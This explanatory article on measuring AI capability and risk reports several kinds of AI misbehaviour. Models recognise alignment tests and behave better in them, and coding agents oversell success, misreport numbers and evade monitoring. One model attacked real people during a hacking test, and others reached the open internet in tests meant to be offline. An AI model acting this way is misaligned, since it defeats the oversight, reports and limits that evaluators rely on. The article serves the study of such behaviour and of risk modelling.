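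A little extra training can draw more out of a model than instructions alone. In an experiment that METR's *Notes* summarise, researchers trained four reasoning models on small sets of examples of following instructions about their written reasoning. On tasks unlike those examples, the models' average rate of following such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%, so testers who relied on instructions alone would have measured about a third of the rate reached after training. It is debatable whether the training revealed an ability or added one, but this hardly matters for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can do the same training.

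A test score can understate what a model could do with better elicitation, but it can also overstate how useful the model's work is. Recent AI agents wrote code changes that passed a well-known coding benchmark, but METR found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of them.

### Tests that models outgrow

Tests also measure ability less reliably when a model scores very high. METR's main measure of ability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human takes. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%. This works well only if the test includes plenty of tasks that are too long for the model.

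Such tasks have been running out. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that in March the suite had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

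If a model passes nearly every task in a suite like this, the results fit a time horizon of 60 hours about as well as one of 600. They still prove that the model is very capable, but they can't show that it falls short of some higher level, as an argument from inability requires.

METR has since built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the best models would reach 108 hours in a little over seven months. A skilled person working 40 hours a week would need almost three weeks to complete one task of that length. METR usually pays people to attempt its tasks to find out how long they take, so each doubling makes a new suite more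 expensive to build.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. It most undermines behavioural tests, in which evaluators give a model a chance to do something wrong and see whether it does. A model that recognises the test may behave well during it and badly elsewhere.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it acts as its developers intend). *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

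A model can consider that it may be in a test and still do what it would have done anyway, so the 96% doesn't show that the test results are wrong. A post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this evaluation invariance and discusses an Anthropic figure that comes closer to measuring it. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the findings. In 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, they linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. For three earlier models, the share was between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how those choices would have differed without that awareness.

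*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a honeypot, a test that tempts the model to misbehave, in this case by cheating on a task. When one added line told the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.1 cheated more, but its behaviour when told about the test was a much better guide to its behaviour when not told. The experiment covered a single environment and used a far more blatant cue than a careful tester would leave, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

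Models often don't need to be told that they are being tested. In November, three researchers writing for METR used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a honeypot.

This makes results ambiguous when a test finds no misbehaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports no confirmed case of sabotage of safety research by four models working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. In a later round, AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about these results because evaluation awareness was rising and the tests covered a limited range of misbehaviour.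 The difference could mean that Opus 4.7 is better behaved than Mythos Preview or that it is better at recognising tests.

Bad results are easier to interpret, although a developer might object that the model misbehaved only because it thought the situation wasn't real. In July 2026, for example, during a test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

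### How much a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much test recognition weakens a clean result. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden dangerous tendency, and the model then passes a test. The test would catch the tendency 90% of the time if it were there, and a model without it always passes.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the tendency and 10 of those would pass, along with all 900 of the others. The chance that a model which passed has the tendency is therefore 10/910, or about 1%. If recognition cuts the catch rate to 20%, 80 of the 100 dangerous models pass, and the chance is 80/980, or about 8%. The same clean result now barely changes the evaluator's mind. In general, with a prior probability π and a catch rate c, the probability after a clean test is

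π(1 − c) / [π(1 − c) + (1 − π)].

| Catch rate | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 33% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 8.2% | 44% |

The catch rate could plausibly fall from 90% to 20%. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7. If the catch rate fell in the same proportion, it would go from 90% to about 19%.

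More tests would help if each had an independent 20% chance of catching the tendency. Eleven of them would then do slightly better than one test with a 90% catch rate. But a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others built the same way. Suppose the catch rate is 20% because there is a 78% chance that a dangerous model recognises every test in the suite and a 22% chance that it recognises none. Thousands of clean tests would then leave the evaluator's probability that the model is dangerous at about 8%, almost the same as after the first test.

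The evaluator also has to estimate the catch rate, usually with little evidence. If catch rates of 90% and 20% seem equally likely, a dangerous model has an average 45% chance of passing, and a clean test lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 5%.

### More realistic tests

If models recognise tests because the tests look fake, evaluators can try to make them more realistic. *AutoHoney*, a project from Google DeepMind, automatically builds honeypots and places them in the code of real software. The researchers gave models goals that conflicted with their work, some as arbitrary as promoting mechanical pencils, and checked whether the models pursued those goals covertly. Models that recognised a test usually held back, but some pursued the goals anyway.

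Planting a goal in a model is a good way to estimate a catch rate, because researchers know there is something to catch. But a goal planted through instructions or documents may be easier to expose than one that arose in training, in which case the estimate is too high.

Suppose greater realism raised the catch rate in the example from 20% to 60%. A clean test would then lower the evaluator's 10% to about 4%, recovering more than half of what was lost because the model recognised the test. The gain may not last, because a later model could notice details that this one missed. METR expected that Opus 4.6 could recognise Anthropic's tests as artificial, even though Anthropic had newly generated many of the scenarios.

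### Evidence from inside the model

Evaluators can also look for signs that a model recognised a test or was holding back. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review exposed many cases of cheating and helped to establish that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

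This kind of evidence is only as good as the match between what a model writes and what determines its behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) is the technical report behind AISI's December findings. It concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

Tools that read a model's internal activity depend less on what the model writes. With results like Anthropic's, an evaluator could set aside the 43% of transcripts in which awareness of a test influenced a choice and rely on the other 57%. This would recover some evidence, but the 57% may contain the milder situations, in which even a dangerous model would have had little reason to misbehave. The tools may also miss some cases in which the model recognised the test. A more direct check is to compare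 the same model's behaviour in the same situation with and without the belief that it is being tested, as peralice did by using a single line of text.

Outside evaluators often can't do this work because they receive only the finished model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, lists evaluation awareness among the limits of such late testing and argues that outside evaluators need the same access as employees.

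### Records of real use

In real use there is no test for a model to recognise, and people have begun to search records of it for misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote code. About 2% of the sessions, or roughly 170, contained severe cases of overselling success, and about 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring. For misbehaviour this common, records of real use give a direct estimate of its frequency that doesn't depend on fooling the model.

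It is much weaker evidence about rare or deliberately delayed misbehaviour. If none of the 8,600 sessions had contained some worse kind of act, the 95% upper bound on its rate would have been about 1 in 2,900 sessions, and agents run far more sessions than that. A tendency that appears only when the stakes are high might never appear in ordinary coding work. The evidence also comes late, since most of it is from people already using the model. Companies can get some of it earlier by monitoring their own staff's use, as OpenAI does, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

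Reviewers also have to recognise misbehaviour when they see it. When peralice skimmed Fable 5.2 runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account of its work was so convincing that the grader seemed wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

Researchers can estimate what share of incidents a search of old records catches by checking whether it finds the ones they already know about. After four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during hacking tests that were supposed to be offline, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. At 95% confidence, finding all four shows only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents. Even that assumes that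 undiscovered incidents are no harder to spot than the four that people had already noticed.

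## Combining probabilities across safeguards and steps to harm

The tests described so far measure one safeguard or one ability at a time. For a model to contribute to a catastrophe, several safeguards usually have to fail and an attacker has to complete several steps, so estimating the overall risk requires combining the results. The failures are often not independent, which makes the arithmetic harder.

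### Layers that share a weakness

Suppose a model has three safeguards, each of which misses 1 in 100 dangerous requests. If they fail independently, the probability that all three miss a given dangerous request is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million. If they all miss the same requests, the probability is 1 in 100, and two of the safeguards add no protection.

The separate failure rates don't reveal which of these is closer to the truth. For n safeguards with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the laws of probability guarantee only that

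max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ.

The probability that all three safeguards fail can be anywhere from 0 to 1 in 100. It can be lower than 1 in a million if each safeguard is strong where the others are weak. The same limits apply to the probability that an attacker completes several steps, because every step has to succeed.

Engineers often use a common-cause model for the cases in between. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that defeats all of them at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. With three safeguards that each fail with probability p,

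P(all fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³.

If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared by all three, the probability that all three fail together is 0.001 + 0.0000007, or about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that probability comes from the shared cause, so adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change it.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability that all three safeguards fail |
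|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

AI safeguards can fail together for several reasons. A developer may train a model and its filter on similar examples, leaving both weak on the same unusual requests. Attacks also differ from mechanical wear because attackers deliberately look for requests that get past every safeguard.

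Assuming that safeguards fail independently is tempting because it saves testing. By the 3/n rule, 300 tests without a failure on each of three safeguards support a bound of 1 in 100 for each. Multiplying the bounds gives 1 in a million from only 900 tests. To support that figure directly, the developer would have to test all three safeguards together on 3 million dangerous requests and see every one stopped.

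An easier check is to collect requests that got past one safeguard and see how many of them the others stop. If the first safeguard misses 1% of requests, the second misses 30% of those, and the third misses half of those that get past the second, the probability that a request gets past all three is 0.01 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 1 in 670. This multiplication is valid however closely the failures are related, because each later rate is measured only on requests that the earlier safeguards missed. But the result holds only for the kinds of request in the collection, and attackers will try others.

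### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

Having different people build each layer seems an obvious way to make failures independent. Software engineers had hoped to do this by asking separate teams to write the same program and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested whether such programs fail independently.

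Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million new inputs. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

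Some of the students had made equivalent mistakes without talking to each other. Several, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which sometimes gives wrong answers because of rounding. Voting still helped a good deal. By Knight and Leveson's counts, a single program failed on average about 700 times per million inputs, and a majority vote among three failed about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once.

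Failures can coincide even when the builders share no mistaken ideas, because some cases are harder than others. If 2% of dangerous requests are hard to recognise, and each of three safeguards misses half of these and catches all the easier ones, then each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 overall, as before. Even if the three fail independently on hard requests, they all miss 1 in 8 of them, so the combined failure rate is 1 in 400.

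### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem on a larger scale when they tried to calculate the risk of a reactor accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published their results in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure in a complex system.

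An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each protection works. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and the containment building fails 1 time in 10 after that, the branch that ends in a radiation release has a probability of 1 in a million per year.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and it can supply the figures for an event tree. Suppose emergency cooling fails if both of its pumps fail or if it loses power. If each pump fails independently 1 time in 100, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If the power also fails 1 time in 100, the cooling fails slightly more than 1 time in 100. Almost all of that risk comes from the power supply, so adding a third pump would barely reduce it.

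The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It recognized that failures could share a cause, but had little data on how often this happened. For some of these failures, it took the geometric mean of two probabilities, one assuming independence and the other assuming complete dependence. For the three safeguards above, this method would give 1 in 10,000, a compromise with no evidence behind it. In March 1975, a few months before the final report, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to some cables while checking for air leaks with a candle. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor.

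In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reported that it could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the error bounds were "greatly understated". In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its support for the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

The method survived because Lewis's group thought fault trees and event trees were the right tools. One of the study's main findings also survived. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, but the study attributed more of the risk to small leaks, routine disturbances and operators' mistakes. Two months after the Commission's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and its operators misread what was happening. The method, called probabilistic risk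 assessment, is now central to nuclear regulation in the United States, and the Commission uses a benchmark of less than one case of core damage per 10,000 reactor-years.

### A model of AI-assisted ransomware

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, wants AI to follow the same path. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) treats risk as the product of how often an attack begins, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm it does. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state.

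They chose the nine by combining types of attacker, target and method, and keeping combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to become worse with AI. In the scenario they describe most fully, criminal groups of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees using ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

Murray and colleagues next estimated a baseline, the damage such groups would do without useful help from AI. They started from an estimate of 700 groups and individuals who use other criminals' ransomware, then estimated what share were groups of the right size, attacked companies of this size and used the methods in the scenario. That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of 1 to 40.

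Nobody publishes how many attacks such a group attempts, so they made three rough calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and settled on 200. For an attempt to succeed, the criminals had to complete nine steps that could fail, with estimated probabilities between 50% and 90%. Multiplied together, these come to 6.4%. With average damage of about $0.8 million per successful attack, the baseline is

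10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

To connect these figures to AI, Murray and colleagues chose two benchmarks whose tasks they could rank by difficulty. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws. They represented an AI system's ability by the hardest task it could complete, and matched each factor in the model to one of the benchmarks. Estimators then judged each factor's value if the criminals had an AI system of a given ability. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario only, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five kinds of expert, did it for all nine scenarios.

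These estimates went into a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities depend directly on which others. If sᵢ is success at step i and B is the benchmark level, the probability that the whole attack succeeds is

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B).

Each probability is conditional on the attacker having completed the earlier steps, so the formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent. But estimators have to consider what earlier success implies. An attacker who has completed five steps is probably skilled or has found a poorly defended company, and either would make the sixth step easier.

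Finally, a computer drew a random value for every factor from the range an estimator had given, multiplied the values together, and repeated this 100,000 times. Each repetition used a single estimator's ranges for every factor, so that one estimator's pessimistic answers were not mixed with another's more optimistic ones.

### What came out

With the simulated experts and AI of late 2025, the ransomware scenario produced expected annual damage of between $8.8 million (5th percentile) and $1.75 billion (95th percentile), a 199-fold difference. Comparing these figures with the $102 million baseline doesn't show the effect of AI, because the baseline comes from multiplying best guesses, while the range comes from random draws. For an AI system that could complete the hardest tasks selected from both benchmarks, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion.

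The range describes epistemic uncertainty about average annual damage. It doesn't show how much worse than average a bad year could be. Murray and colleagues warn that rare, extremely costly attacks may cause a large part of the harm and are hard for experts to factor into their estimates.

In like-for-like comparisons, AI of late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. In some scenarios AI mainly increased the number of attacks, and in others it increased their success rate or the damage from each attack.

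Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools of the time would get in the way of such skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues traced part of the apparent fall to the way the estimators expressed their uncertainty. Some baseline ranges had a long tail of high values, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ones. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same.

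In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the humans predicted much larger increases in damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion doesn't reflect this disagreement, because it comes from the simulated experts alone.

### How errors compound

The total is so uncertain because it is a product of uncertain factors. In the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, the factors had these ranges:

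| Factor | 5th percentile | 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 58 | 16 |
| Attempts per group per year | 71 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.44% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.28 million | $1.84 million | 7 |
| Total damage per year | $8.8 million | $1.75 billion | 199 |

Multiplying the ratios for the four factors gives about 30,000. The total has a much narrower range because random draws seldom put every factor at the same extreme. If the factors' errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, their ranges combine to a ratio of about 200, almost exactly what the sampling produced.

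The range is therefore about right only if the errors are close to independent. If the estimators have underestimated AI in general, they have probably underestimated its effect on all four factors, and the true figure could lie far above the top of the range. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independent parameters and rarely justify the assumption, even though AI abilities tend to improve together. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, because five parameters form 10 pairs that might be related and ten parameters form 45. Each related pair would need its own estimate, which could add more uncertainty than it removed.

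Some of the connections between factors are hard to see. One of the three calculations behind the estimate of 200 attempts a year divided the number of successful attacks by an assumed success rate of about 10%. Evidence that the true rate is half that would therefore double the number of attempts this calculation gives.

### Bands instead of points

Another response to scarce data is to use broad bands instead of precise probabilities. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that assessors should estimate the likelihood and severity of new or very rare events this way, for example by order of magnitude. A neural network has no parts with known failure rates, unlike a power network, which an engineer can divide into generators, transformers and cables. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing a neural network to modelling a control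 system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

Their method also searches for dangers more widely than SaferAI's. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and trace paths forward from these to possible harms and backward from harms to their possible causes. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate, and a tool combines the estimates into a report card. Murray and colleagues consider the method systematic but think the number of scenarios could be overwhelming.

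As Murray and colleagues summarise it, the method estimates the likelihood of a harmful scenario as

P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

Using only three factors requires fewer estimates than SaferAI's models do, but each estimate has to cover more. Multiplying probability bands also produces a wider band. Suppose a capability has a probability between 1 in 10 and 1, and misuse and harm each have a conditional probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The product then lies anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, so an assessor can't tell whether the system meets a limit within that range.

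### Missing pathways and missing safeguards

Jackson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop of 22 experts. Much of its criticism comes from people who build these models, including co-authors Malcolm Murray and Anna Katariina Wisakanto.

One of their main concerns is that the set of scenarios may be incomplete. Nine scenarios cover only some of the ways criminals could use AI, and nobody has an objective test for whether a set is large enough. Cybersecurity has a long record of attacks and established lists of methods, but accidents in which people lose control of an AI system have no past cases to base a list on. The workshop discussion suggested that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk.

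A lower bound on risk can show that a system's safety measures are inadequate, but not that they are adequate. If the total risk from a few well-supported scenarios already exceeds the acceptable level, including the scenarios the modellers left out wouldn't bring it back down. If the total is below that level, the missing scenarios could still raise it above.

SaferAI's models also leave out the AI developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues assumed that criminals had complete access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, since people were still finding ways around the safeguards on leading models. The models therefore don't estimate the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access. To estimate that probability, a developer would need to know how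 often its safeguards fail together and how many times attackers try. If each attempt independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past every layer, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The models also leave out improvements in victims' defences, which could make them overestimate the damage. If a model omits some dangers and exaggerates others, its total isn't reliable even as a lower bound.

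### Benchmarks that measure something else

The link from benchmark scores to damage is probably the weakest part of SaferAI's models. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for persuading people, although deception is central to several of the attacks. For ransom negotiations they used Cybench, reasoning that some of its tasks involve cryptography and that strong encryption might give criminals a better bargaining position. They concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

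Jackson and colleagues argue that benchmarks are better at showing that an ability exists than how likely people are to use it or what would happen if they did. Benchmarks hold conditions constant so that researchers can compare AI systems, but real attackers adapt and companies differ from one another. Estimators have to use judgement to account for these differences, so a score that looks objective may contribute little to the final figure.

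The baseline may also become harder to establish. Murray and colleagues relied on figures from years when few criminals used AI. As more criminals adopt it, there will be fewer attacks without AI to compare against. Jackson and colleagues expect that the only way to measure AI's effect may eventually be to recruit people and compare their performance with and without it.

### Checking a model against the world

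Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but there are no such records for AI catastrophes. A few years without a catastrophe would also be little evidence of how likely one is. Ten years would pass without one 99% of the time if the true chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, and 90% of the time if it were 1 in 100.

Ordinary cybercrime is easier to check. Murray and colleagues calculated that their baseline implied about $20 million a year in ransoms for the ten groups. They scaled this up to everyone they thought was doing this work and got about $600 million, compared with the $813 million that a blockchain analysis company reported for ransoms worldwide in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but it tests only the product of the factors. Half as many attempts with twice the success rate would have given the same total but different implications for which defences would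 help. The calculation also assumes that all these criminals earn about the same.

Experiments can test some of the steps separately. For example, a trial that measures how much an AI system helps novice hackers can show whether the estimates for those steps were right. Modellers can also change one input at a time to see which inputs affect the result. As Jackson and colleagues say, a model can pass this sort of check and still be wrong about the world.

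### The case for a flawed model

Murray and colleagues accept many of these criticisms and advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They argue that specific numbers still let experts find exactly where they disagree. Someone who believes there are forty criminal groups rather than ten can change that one figure and see the baseline rise from $102 million to about $410 million, but could not adjust a verbal rating such as "low" in this way.

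With an explicit model, researchers can also calculate how far better information would narrow the range of estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the chance that an attempt succeeds is the most uncertain of the four factors. If researchers learned its exact value, and the errors in the other factors were independent, the ratio of the top of the range to the bottom would fall from about 200 to about 50, which is still far from a tight bound. Across all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that every factor contributed substantially to the uncertainty, so no single study could remove most of it.

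This defence covers only the uncertainty the modellers included. Experts might agree on every figure in the ransomware model and still reject the total, because they think higher profits will attract more criminals or repeated losses will make companies spend more on security. The model only multiplies its factors and has no term for either effect.

Jackson and colleagues therefore favour building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Two models might differ widely on total damage but agree on which of three defences would prevent the most, and a developer could reasonably act on that ranking. Agreement would be weaker evidence if the models relied on the same benchmarks and experts, since they could all be wrong together, like Knight and Leveson's programs. Rough or lower-bound estimates may also be enough to rank defences. But Jackson and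 colleagues suggest that a regulator enforcing a risk threshold may need conservative assumptions and an upper bound, which a model with missing pathways can't supply.

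## Expert judgement as a source of probabilities

When researchers have no data for part of a risk model, they usually ask experts. SaferAI, for example, asked nine cybersecurity specialists how much more often criminals break into networks when they have a better AI system, because nobody has records of this. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists and combine them. Nuclear engineers and climate scientists also use it. It can supply a number for almost any question, including ones the experts know very little about.

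### From a question to a number

For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. People who accept such invitations may be more interested in AI, or more worried about it, than those who decline, so the group isn't a random sample of the profession.

The organisers asked about each factor in the ransomware model separately. Ten factors at five levels of AI ability would have required 50 estimates from each expert, so the organisers skipped any step that criminals already completed at least 85% of the time without AI.

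Each expert first worked alone and gave four numbers per estimate: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. Experts tend to be less overconfident when they choose their own range and then say how sure they are of it than when they have to produce, say, a 90% range. These experts also wrote down their reasons. They then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop run by superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events) and revised their estimates in private.

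The last step is to combine the experts' answers. Murray and colleagues weighted the experts equally and kept their disagreement by having the computer pick one at random for each simulated draw. Organisers who want a single figure have to choose a type of average, which can greatly change the result. If three experts put a probability at 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the median is 1 in 100, the geometric mean is about 1 in 215, and the ordinary mean is about 1 in 27 because it depends mostly on the highest estimate.

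Some of the answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently having overlooked it, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts were hardly any less certain when their estimates were far from the average.

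### The Delphi method

This procedure is a variant of the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. In the classic version the experts never meet. They send their estimates and reasons to a facilitator, who circulates an anonymous summary, and they revise their estimates over several rounds until these settle. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague, or to change one's mind without embarrassment.

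The method is slow and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round study typically takes three to four months. A risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, took several hundred experts and multiple years.

There is reasonable evidence that the Delphi method improves accuracy. In 1999 the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed experiments that compared Delphi groups with the simple average of people who had not exchanged views. The Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. But many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions, so they are weaker evidence about specialists estimating the chance of something that has never happened.

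A Delphi group can also converge on a shared mistake, particularly if its members have read the same papers. If the errors of n experts are equally large and have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their estimates is only as good as averaging those of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, nine experts are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 1.98. Inviting more people of the same kind therefore soon stops helping.

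### Weighting experts by their record

Organisers can test experts instead of treating them equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, which he called the classical model. Alongside the real questions, experts answer calibration questions from their own field, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above.

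Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true answer below the range, one above it, and nine on each side of the median within it. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, deviate from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored. An expert who matches the pattern exactly scores 1. If six answers fall outside the range, three at each end, and the rest divide evenly around the median, the score is about 0.1. If ten fall outside, the score is about 0.0001.

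An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also gives a score for information, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to

calibration score × information score,

and is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. If the three experts above gave equally informative ranges, the best calibrated would get about nine-tenths of the total weight and the worst almost none.

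Researchers disputed for some time whether weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions works better than weighting them equally. A fair test must set the weights using some of the questions and check them on the others. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen ran such a test on a small set of studies and found no clear advantage. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke ran one on 33 more recent studies, and the performance-weighted combination beat equal weights in 26 of them. About seven in ten of the experts in those studies had calibration scores below 0.05, so specialists are often much too sure of their answers.

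The classical model works best when the calibration questions resemble the real ones. A volcanologist's estimates for past eruptions are a fairly good test of their estimates for the next one. AI has not caused a catastrophe, so organisers can test experts only on more ordinary questions, such as how well a model will do in a trial, and hope that skill at these carries over to estimating the risk of catastrophe.

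### Experts on AI and epidemics

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, was at the time the largest study of experts' views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. It asked them to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change under 13 scenarios about what AI could do.

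| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% |

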